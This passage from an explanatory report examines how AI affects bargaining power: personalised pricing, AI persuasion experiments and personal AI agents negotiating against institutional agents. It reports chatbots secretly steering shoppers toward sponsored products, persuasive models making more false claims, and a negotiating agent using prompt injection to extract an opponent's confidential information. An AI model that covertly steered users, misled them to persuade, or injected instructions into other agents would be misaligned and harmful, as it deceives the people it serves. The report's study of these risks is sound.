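Uber could therefore say truthfully that its average share hadn't changed, even though it now took more than a quarter of most fares. It lost money on some trips and kept more than half the fare on others. Its share tended to be largest on expensive trips, where drivers also earned less per minute. For each hour a driver spent on trips, the amount left from fares after the driver's pay rose from £8.47 in 2020–2022 to £11.70 in 2023–2024. Unlike the pay figures, these don't appear to be adjusted for inflation.

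Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. A statistical model trained on trips from before the change could no longer predict what a trip would pay, so experienced drivers probably lost some of the benefit of knowing which jobs to take. But models trained on trips from 2023 predicted pay well in 2024, so drivers might be able to learn the new pattern if Uber didn't change it for long enough.

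Most of the fall in hourly pay came from drivers spending more time waiting. Pay for time spent on trips and driving to passengers fell by only about 3 percent, while pay for all available time fell by about 14 percent. Drivers told Binns and colleagues that Uber had recruited too many new drivers, which would lengthen waits however Uber set its prices. Waiting drivers cost Uber very little, so it has little reason to recruit fewer. Uber's advantage in bargaining power here is real, but it doesn't depend on knowing the lowest pay any driver would accept.

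The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the changes, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers had volunteered for the study, perhaps because they were already unhappy with Uber. The study also doesn't show that Uber calculates how little each driver will accept. But Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour.

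*FairFare* (2025) collected data on 76,625 rides by 45 American drivers between 2017 and 2024. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 before tips. The difference wasn't all profit for the platform, since passengers' payments also covered fees. A sample of 45 drivers is too small to represent the whole country.

Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, is a clearer case of personalisation. Two academics at the University of Auckland, writing in Inside Retail, report that the company has documented systems for choosing which drivers receive incentives, including some personalised earnings challenges. Such a system could offer a $50 bonus to a driver who would otherwise stay at home and nothing to one who would work anyway. Both might then do the same work, but the more willing driver would earn $50 less. This resembles the pharmacy that gives no discounts to its regular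 customers.

Personalised incentives can also benefit workers and passengers. For example, a bonus may persuade a driver to work who would otherwise have stayed at home, so passengers wait less. The academics acknowledge this, and say there is no strong evidence that big companies know everyone's exact limit. Lyft's documents show that a platform can give different drivers different incentives, but not how much money this takes from drivers as a group.

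### What would settle the question

The evidence is strongest on what firms are able to do. Browsing histories can help to predict who will buy, software can combine many sources of data about one person, and platforms can vary pay from trip to trip. No study described here shows that a seller can identify exactly the most a real person would pay, but a seller doesn't need to be that precise. In the computer game example, the seller earned far more than it did with a single price, even though every estimate was wrong by $10.

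The Associated Press reports that nobody knows how widely businesses actually use personal information to set prices. Groundwork Collaborative says that Walmart has applied for patents on technology for setting individual prices, according to CBS News' *Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*. Walmart says it does not and will not use a customer's personal information or willingness to pay to set an individual price. Applying for a patent doesn't show that a company uses the technology, but a company's denial is hard to check from outside, and Jay Zagorsky of Boston University told CBS News that businesses have nothing to gain from admitting to the practice.

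Nobody has measured the total loss either. As a rough guide, if a household spends $20,000 a year with companies that use these tools, and the tools raise what it pays by 1 to 4 percent, it would lose $200 to $800 a year. That would matter to a poor family, but it would be a societal harm rather than a catastrophe. The loss could be larger where one company knows much more than its competitors, or where people have no alternative. Households could lose nothing, or even gain, where several well-informed sellers compete.

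A controlled trial would give a better answer. A large retailer could stop using personal data for a random sample of its customers, then compare what they bought, what they paid and how much profit it made from them with the same figures for its other customers. The comparison would have to include discounts and search rankings, and the trial would have to run long enough for customers and competitors to respond. Sales figures alone wouldn't be enough, because the trial would also have to distinguish money taken from existing buyers from money earned by serving new ones.

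To study pay, researchers would need every offer a platform made, including those drivers refused. They could then compare offers for near-identical trips at the same time and place, and check whether drivers who accepted low offers later received lower ones. Uber drivers in the UK have already obtained some of this information through data access requests, and British and European shoppers have similar rights. In the United States, the FTC could order companies to hand over the records.

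## Whether AI persuasion gives institutions lasting influence over people

An insurer that can't work out how much a customer would pay may still be able to get her to pay more if its AI system convinces her that she needs extra cover. One such conversation earns the insurer a sale, but lasting influence would require persuasion that reaches many people, holds their attention and changes what they do as well as what they say. The effects would also have to last or be easy to reproduce, and outweigh the influence of rivals, friends and critics.

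### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

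The AI systems, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved opinions about 13 points further than the control chat did. The human persuaders moved opinions less than the AI systems, even though the best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Average effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
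| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | £30 an hour, 8 hours of paid research, own choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | The same, plus 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

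The last figure comes from the second experiment alone. By the same measure, AI's lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the first two experiments, no individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of humans.

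In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to a canvasser or to Claude. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7p and Claude by about 21p. Claude's advantage is large, but the stakes were tiny, and typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage because they usually speak to donors.

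### Winning by volume

AI's lead seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI systems replied almost instantly with 294 words. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

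The researchers also slowed some of the AI systems to human speed and limited their replies to about 55 words. These systems were about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero, give or take 1.7 points. They made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for unrestricted AI. Because the restriction changed speed and length together, the experiment can't show which matters more. It also provides little evidence about telephone calls, where a 294-word reply would take about two minutes to read aloud. Real sales staff might also do better than the debaters, who weren't allowed to paste in prepared answers.

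Earlier experiments point to the same explanation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27 percent more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values made them less persuasive. Conversations were also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so an insurer would probably gain more from a chat than a letter.

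Training increased the effect further. The researchers used more than 56,000 past conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change somebody's opinion. A small, freely available model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the effect of a much larger commercial model. An institution therefore wouldn't need the most advanced AI to persuade people, but it would need records of which conversations had persuaded people before, such as an insurer's past sales calls and their results.

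Telling a model about a person's opinions and background, or training it on such details, made it only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, much less than expected. The researchers used each person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and some demographic details, which is far less than a company may know about a regular customer. But the result suggests that the personal data discussed in the previous section may be more useful for setting prices than for persuading people.

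Greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Deliberate lying didn't seem to help, since a model told to invent information made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect them of making things up, so a customer can't count on noticing when a sales system misleads her.

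### Chatbots that steer shoppers

Persuasion about politics is a poor guide to persuasion in shopping, where people may care less about the subject and have to choose something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A computer picked one in five of the displayed books at random to be "sponsored", so a shopper who ignored promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

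| What shoppers used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them secretly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

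The detection score is the percentage of books a shopper named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Shoppers who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22 percent of shoppers who used the openly promotional chatbot reported any bias, but those who did could usually name the right books.

Moving from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change how often shoppers chose sponsored books, but instructing the chatbot to persuade them did. The persuasion seems to have worked mainly by making the other books less appealing. Shoppers were most likely to pick a sponsored book when the chatbot added warnings about the others or described them briefly and flatly. Warning shoppers and labelling the sponsored books reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. Shoppers can use labels to identify the sponsored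 book, but not to see that the chatbot has undersold the rest.

It is less clear how much the shoppers lost. When Salvi and colleagues offered each of them $1 in place of the book, most took the dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After shoppers learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points among those who had used a persuasive chatbot but barely changed among those who had used the search page. Most of those who had kept their book still wanted it, which could mean that the chatbot had found them a good book or that it had convinced them so well that the truth made little difference. A real shop would also have a reason to sponsor its most profitable products rather than random ones, and its customers would be spending their own money.

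Other experiments suggest the result is not unusual. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant steered people towards one of several products. About 36 percent of participants would have chosen differently if it had steered them the other way. *LLMAdBench* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which users often failed to recognise personalised adverts inside chatbot replies and sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed adverts.

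Shoppers can defend themselves against chatbots' sponsored recommendations if they know what to ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) builds on an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle instruction from the company running them, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. It tested short requests that a user without technical knowledge could add. The best request made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer across ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. However, a shopper must first suspect that she needs this defence, and a company could tell its chatbot to resist such requests. The tests also measured what models recommended, not what people bought.

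### From a changed answer to power

A 13-point change in an experiment can shrink to a much smaller average change across a population, because many people never have the full conversation. Suppose an insurer wants a million customers to believe that cheap policies are risky. If one in ten opens its chat window and half of those stay for the whole conversation, the average change across all customers is only 0.65 points, even if the AI works as well as it did in the experiments.

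Exposure therefore matters as much as skill. Exposure to AI is already common in shopping. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45 percent of American consumers use AI to research products and that about 23 percent made a purchase with its help in December 2025, but those figures don't measure how often the AI promoted anything. Political campaigns and insurers, by contrast, have to reach people who may not want to hear from them, and platforms can block automated accounts.

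It is hard to judge from paid experiments how much attention people would otherwise give a persuasive AI. Participants in the 2025 study could have collected their fee after two exchanges but continued for seven on average, about nine minutes. Still, they had signed up for a paid survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt many people would voluntarily hold long political discussions with AI. A customer whose insurance claim has been rejected has less choice, because she must deal with the insurer's system to get her money.

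The effects fade, but some last for months. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from their first three experiments again, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a longer period than earlier studies of AI persuasion.

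If the insurer's campaign faded at the same rate, its 0.65 points would shrink to about 0.1. But an institution can repeat the conversation. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40 percent of any change survived until the next one, the change would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 points just before it. This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which none of these studies tested. People might become more trusting with repetition, or they might tire of the same arguments.

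How long persuasion lasts also matters more for some purposes than for others. A voter has to stay convinced until election day, but someone buying insurance only has to stay convinced until she signs a year-long contract. The contract may still bind her after the belief has faded, so the insurer would need to persuade her again only once a year.

Changing what people do is a harder test of persuasion than changing what they say. AI changed small choices in the donation and book experiments, but when the researchers gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no remaining effect. They also cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. None of the experiments described here tested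 whether AI could make someone accept lower pay, a worse loan or a smaller insurance payout, which are the decisions that matter most to bargaining power.

In the experiments, each participant also talked to only one persuader, and nobody argued the other side. Salvi and colleagues even asked shoppers not to look up the books online, which ruled out the easiest way to check the chatbot's advice. Outside the laboratory, a shopper could read reviews, ask a friend or consult a second AI system. But opposing views are easier to find in some situations than in others. Rival insurers have a reason to contradict an insurer's sales pitch, while a worker discussing her pay with her employer's system, or a claimant dealing with a benefits agency, may hear from nobody else.

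### Why the effects might stay small

Sceptics can point to 59 experiments, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which political adverts had small effects whatever the message, context or audience. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that how often people see a message varies much more than how persuasive it is. A weak message that everyone sees may therefore matter more than a persuasive one that few people read. On this view, people's settled opinions and lack of time still limit persuasion when AI is used.

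Rival persuaders may also cancel each other out. If every insurer uses equally persuasive AI, each could lead customers to doubt what the others say, and none would gain much. Cheap persuasion could even help weaker parties, since a tenants' group that can't afford a communications team could use the same technology as its landlord. This argument is strong when both sides can reach the same people, but weaker when the institution controls the conversation, as an insurer does on its own website.

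People might also learn to dismiss arguments that come from AI, though there is little sign of this so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-written didn't make them less persuasive, and labels and a warning likewise had little effect on shoppers. The shoppers' reaction to discovering the promotion is better evidence for the sceptics. If a company repeatedly steered its customers, journalists or competitors could expose it, and the customers might then distrust its later advice.

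### The trusted assistant

These limits apply less clearly to an assistant that people consult every day. Users start the conversation themselves and pay attention because they want an answer, whereas an advertiser has to find its audience. Daily use also gives the assistant many chances to reinforce beliefs that would otherwise fade. If it can fill in forms or buy things, users can act on its advice with little further effort. They may also hear no opposing view, because they would normally use the assistant to check what other people tell them.

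In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) extends this argument by imagining glasses with an assistant that sees and hears everything the wearer does and speaks to them throughout the day. The assistant could earn the wearer's trust, find out their reservations about a product and work on each in turn, as a good salesperson does. Rosenberg offers a forecast and proposals rather than experimental evidence. He says that using AI to sell customers more is "not a societal threat" in itself, but he is more worried that governments or companies could use the same methods to spread propaganda.

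The expert-persuasion experiments couldn't test this argument because the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note, as a limit on their findings, that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, so AI may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. The same effect would make AI more persuasive if people came to trust an assistant in the same way.

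The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is the best evidence on how often people hand over their judgement to an assistant. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of risk, and checked a sample of its ratings against human ones. They classed handing over decisions as severe when the user let the assistant make many decisions in different parts of her life.

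| What could happen to the user | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| She forms false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| She adopts value judgements that aren't her own | 1 in 2,100 |
| She hands over important decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic reports that mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. At the rates for severe cases, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs and about 17,000 with severe cases of people handing over their decisions. The rates are per conversation, not per person, so a few heavy users could account for most cases, or many users could have one each.

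Users typically asked the assistant what to do or what to write, and accepted the answer with little objection. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily gave up their judgement and that Claude went along with it, rather than pushing them in a particular direction. The study is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, but it shows that some users would be easy to steer if a company chose to. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 3 percent of conversations about law and government and 1.2 percent of those about business and finance, compared with at least 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle.

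Signs of harm were rarer than signs of risk. Sharma and colleagues found evidence that users had adopted a false belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and had acted inconsistently with their values in about 1 in 5,600. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so. Users who regretted their actions tended to rate the conversations badly, but those who had adopted false beliefs still rated them well. Training an assistant on user ratings would therefore provide little signal about false beliefs.

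An assistant could influence many ordinary choices without causing anything that Sharma and colleagues would count as severe, so these low rates don't mean that only a few people could be steered. The shoppers in the book experiment were only asking for a recommendation, and most still chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted one. Whether a provider would want to steer users this way depends on its conflicts of interest. Nobody has yet published an experiment in which people used an assistant for months while it quietly favoured a sponsor and they could still get advice elsewhere.

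Hackenburg and colleagues identify another route to concentrated influence, which doesn't require one side to have better AI than the other. A model's supplier could decide which positions the model will argue for and which it will refuse to defend. If two political campaigns rent the same model, or an insurer and a campaign for tougher insurance rules do, the supplier could help one side make its case to the public and leave the other to write its own arguments.

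## Whether a personal AI agent can match an institution's

In the persuasion experiments, AI systems talked directly to the people they were trying to influence. A customer could avoid such a conversation by having a personal agent deal with her insurer's system. Her agent wouldn't get tired or embarrassed, and it could read a long reply as quickly as the insurer's system could write one. But the insurer's system has the same strengths, so the price she pays may depend on which one negotiates better.

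### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2026) describes three ways access to AI agents can be unequal. The first is availability, or whether someone can use an agent at all. A company must offer one where she lives, the law must permit it, and she must be able to afford it and give it instructions. An agent also needs software that lets it log in to accounts, fill in forms, make payments and so on, so access to a chatbot isn't enough.

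Quality is how well a single agent does its job. It depends on the agent's reasoning, knowledge, speed, reliability, ability to use other software and databases, and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. These don't have to improve together. A customer's agent might soon reason as well as her insurer's but still lack access to the insurer's records of past claims.

Quantity is how many agents someone can run at once. Ten agents could ask ten insurers for quotes at the same time. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents improved results on complex tasks, especially harder ones, and several weaker agents sometimes beat a single stronger one. But very similar agents tend to repeat each other's work, so each extra copy adds less.

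Earlier technologies were also unequally available, but Sharp and colleagues argue that agents differ because they do a job for someone instead of helping her do it. A customer has to spend her own time using a price-comparison website, even if she can afford a faster computer. With agents, how much she can get done depends less on her free time and more on how many agents she can pay for. A neighbour's faster computer doesn't harm her, but agents compete directly with each other, so she might lose money if her insurer's agent negotiates better than hers.

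Companies and rich people have always been able to delegate by hiring lawyers and brokers, but AI agents make delegation much cheaper.

### A market run by agents

The best evidence on how much a better agent is worth comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which used real belongings and real money. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to trade with. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they had in mind and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system, without consulting the people they represented.

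Anthropic ran four markets at the same time, with the same people and belongings in each. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know that the models differed. They carried out the deals from only one market, in which every agent used Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

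This design let Anthropic compare how the same person did, and what the same item sold for, with each model. The last column of the table shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

| Measure | Result with Opus instead of Haiku | Likelihood by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
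| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 38% |

The price estimates come from 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. One seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. A laboratory-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku, after the buyer negotiated down Haiku's opening price of $40. It sold for $65 with Opus, after competing buyers bid up Opus's opening price of $60.

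A difference of about $2.50 matters when the median price is $12 and the average is about $20. It matters even more relative to what each side gains from the sale. Suppose a seller would accept $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $25. At $20, each gains $5. If the seller's better agent raises the price by 12.5 percent, to $22.50, the buyer's gain falls by half, to $2.50.

Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers, compared with $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that a buyer lost by using Haiku for the same item, perhaps partly because the two groups traded different things. Anthropic also warns that the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding promising deals, the price estimates may overstate its advantage in haggling. That distinction matters less to the person Opus represented, who benefits from a better price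 whether it came from haggling or from finding a keener buyer.

The experiment didn't include institutions. The participants were Anthropic employees who volunteered to trade with colleagues through the company's own models, in a market that wasn't designed to be especially competitive or adversarial. One participant asked for an agent that would come across as nice rather than as a haggler. An insurer's agent would have no working relationship with the customer to protect, and it would have a large set of records to draw on. The results therefore show that a better model can get a better deal from a weaker one, but not how large the difference would be between a company and its customers.

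### Whether people notice a weaker agent

After the trading, Anthropic showed the participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides.

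Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, but the sample is too small to be sure. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer their Opus results for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so a moderate preference for Opus could easily have gone undetected. Some people may also have noticed the prices and not minded, because they cared more about getting a book they wanted than about losing $3.

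But real customers would find a weak agent even harder to notice. The participants could compare four results side by side, while someone whose agent sells her bike for $38 wouldn't know that another agent could have sold it for $65. A customer renewing her insurance would need to know what a better agent would have paid for the same cover. Review sites could compare agents by sending them to buy the same thing, although that would be harder if companies charged each customer a different price.

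### What people tell their agents

Telling a weak agent to bargain harder may not close the gap. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining sold their items for about $6 more on average, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for those higher asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on selling prices. They didn't help buyers pay less either.

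Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article, reports that 201 employees took part. Half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half had instructions to make sure everybody got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by roughly 0.12, about six times as much.

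The more cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that everyone got one, according to NDTV Profit. That is a small sacrifice among colleagues, but the same habit would be worse in an agent bargaining with an insurer whose own agent had instructions to maximise profit.

Friendliness may still help a personal agent. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as jobs and rental contracts. Realtid reports that warm, empathetic agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones. This may be consistent with the book exchange, because Anthropic changed the agents' goals, and an agent can be polite without conceding anything. A landlord's agent could be better at getting a high rent if it sounds sympathetic rather than harsh.

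One of the agents in Vaccaro's negotiations tried to get confidential information from its opponent by prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message for the other agent to obey. A customer's agent that obeyed such instructions could reveal the most the customer would pay, even if it was otherwise a good negotiator. A company might have security staff to protect its agent, but most customers would have to rely on whoever supplied theirs.

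Different people might get different results from the same model. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that people's demographic characteristics and the way they prompted their agents affected how well the agents did, which Anthropic notes is in some tension with its own finding about instructions. If so, free access to the best model would still leave some people with worse deals than others. An institution could avoid this problem by having specialists write one set of instructions and test it on past cases, then using it with every customer.

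Institutions also have simpler goals. An insurer can tell its agent to earn the most profit and never sell a policy below a certain price. A person may want cheap cover, but also a company that answers the phone, no large bill in December and no more forms than necessary. In the book exchange, each agent learned its owner's tastes from a five-minute chat. To test the agent's understanding, Anthropic compared its ranking of ten books with the owner's. The rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs, while guessing would get about half right. Anthropic found that the agents traded well with what they knew, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners.

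In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had guessed his taste correctly but had no information about what he owned.

A personal agent that could read its owner's email and bank statements would make fewer such mistakes, but it could also reveal more about them. Even the agent in the headphone experiment, which knew only a short description of its customer, revealed roughly what she would pay.

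### When one side is a business

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, studied a situation closer to a deal between a company and its customer. They had nine AI models negotiate over cars, electronic devices and houses, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer had a budget and was told to get the largest discount it could. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are now well behind the best available, so the results are better evidence about differences between agents than about what agents can do today.

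The seller's model affected the discount far more than the buyer's did. When the buyer used GPT-3.5, the weakest negotiator, the average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's model. When the seller used GPT-3.5, it varied by only 2.6 points depending on the buyer's model. On a laptop that retails for $1,000, those differences would be $149 and $26.

This would disadvantage customers, since the company is usually the seller. But in Project Deal, a better model was worth almost the same to buyers as to sellers. One possible reason is that participants were selling second-hand belongings without a fixed retail price. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, both agents knew the shop's price from the start, and the seller only had to stay close to it. The figures of 14.9 and 2.6 points also come from negotiations against the weakest model, which may have been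 unusually easy for a good seller to exploit.

Zhu and colleagues then tested six versions of one model that differed only in size. The larger versions got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, both against each other and against a strong model from another company. But bargaining hard also lost deals. GPT-4o-mini earned the highest profit rate but closed so few deals that it made less total profit than GPT-4.1, which balanced its profit rate with the number of deals it closed. An insurer has the same problem, because an agent that bargains hard with every customer will lose some who would have been profitable.

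A generous budget could also hurt the buyer. Zhu and colleagues tested the buying agents with five budgets, from 80 percent of the wholesale cost to 120 percent of the retail price. Agents with a high budget settled more readily, even though they had instructions to pay as little as possible, and agents with lower budgets got significantly larger discounts on the same products. A customer might therefore do better by telling her agent that she has less to spend. But if an item is worth $100 to her, she tells her agent $80, and the seller won't go below $85, the agent will reject a deal at $85 that would have left her $15 better off.

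Some agents also made mistakes. Buyers exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost, and some pairs kept haggling without reaching a deal. Better models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a company can absorb even rare ones more easily than an individual can. Suppose each side's agent makes a $500 mistake in one deal out of a hundred. A company with 10,000 deals can expect to lose about $50,000 and can cover it by adding $5 to each price. A customer making one deal has a 1 percent chance of losing $500. Repeat players have long had this advantage, and a better model wouldn't remove it, but the agent's supplier could by promising to refund its users' losses.

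### Whether cheap agents will catch up

Cheap models keep getting better and will probably be good enough for many purchases. Sharp and colleagues point out that the cost of running models has been falling and that AI companies may offer basic agents cheaply to attract users. They also expect extra quality to help less and less on some tasks, so a "good enough" agent could handle most everyday jobs.

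A better agent can gain only so much when bargaining over a simple purchase. If a shop would sell a kettle for $30 but no less, the best agent can't get it for $29, and a cheap agent that finds out about the $30 does just as well. A dispute over a house fire gives a better agent more chances to find something its opponent has missed, since it may involve hundreds of damaged items, several expert reports and a contract with many exclusions.

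Where there is no such limit, the relative quality of the two agents determines the outcome. Suppose, for illustration, that each side's share of the surplus is proportional to its agent's skill. An insurer with a skill of 20 would get two-thirds of the surplus from a customer with a skill of 10. If both agents became ten times as good, the insurer would still get two-thirds, so the customer would have no more bargaining power than before. She would catch up only if her agent improved faster than the insurer's or if further improvement stopped mattering. Sharp and colleagues expect basic agents to be widely available but inequality to persist in the most valuable uses. Vaccaro, according to NDTV Profit, similarly thinks that AI could give expert help to people who could never afford a negotiator, but that the gap will grow if the best systems go mainly to those who are already rich.

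#### Data

An insurer can learn by experimenting on its customers. If it made one opening offer to 50,000 customers and a different one to another 50,000, it could reliably detect a one-percentage-point difference in acceptance rates. A customer who renews once a year could never learn that much from her own experience.

The supplier of a customer's AI agent might learn how her insurer negotiates if it acted for 100,000 of that insurer's customers and compared their results. It could find, for instance, that the insurer usually lowers its price after a second refusal. Sharp and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which a dominant company's data improve its agents, the better agents attract more users, and those users produce more data. Suppliers of personal agents could benefit from the same loop. The insurer would still know its own costs, which the supplier could only guess, but both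 sides would have a lot of data, whereas a customer on her own has almost none. Customers would, however, come to depend on a supplier large enough to match their insurer.

#### Numbers

A customer doesn't need many agents for a single purchase. Suppose insurers' quotes for her house are spread evenly between $500 and $700. With one quote she pays $600 on average, with the best of three $550, with the best of nine $520 and with the best of nineteen $510. The first two extra quotes save her $50, and the last ten save only $10. Having many agents matters more for an institution, which has to deal with all its customers. It also matters more in politics, where Sharp and colleagues worry that a well-funded group could use its agents to overwhelm a public consultation with submissions.

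Finding rival offers may also help her more than haggling would. In the earlier example of the $60 item, a rival offer at $85 was worth about $15 to a buyer who would otherwise have gained almost nothing from a final offer. Her agent doesn't need to negotiate as well as the seller's to find a rival offer. In Project Deal, competing bids helped the ruby's seller in the same way, by pushing the price above what Opus had asked for.

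Current agents seem to make poor use of this ability. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a test in which the advertising agency Dentsu gave a credit card to two consumer agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dot. The agents placed 22 orders totaling $1,845.64 at Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Amazon around Black Friday. When Dentsu didn't specify a brand, Muse looked at only one brand eight times out of ten, and Dot looked at fewer than two on average. Muse also waited until Black Friday to buy and paid $14.32 more than it would have in the middle of that week.

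The agents' own habits caused some of the problems, and retailers and the bank caused others. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests, another let through three of nearly 150, and the bank flagged four payments as possible fraud. This was a small test by an agency that advises brands, so it can't show how common such obstacles are. But an agent that can't access a retailer's site can't compare its prices, and a better model won't necessarily fix that.

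A cheap agent is therefore most likely to be good enough when the product is simple and several companies sell it, all of which allow agents, and least likely in a complicated dispute with a company that has years of records on the customer. Better cheap models would help in both cases, but the company in the dispute would still have its records and its ability to make final offers.

### A test with a real company

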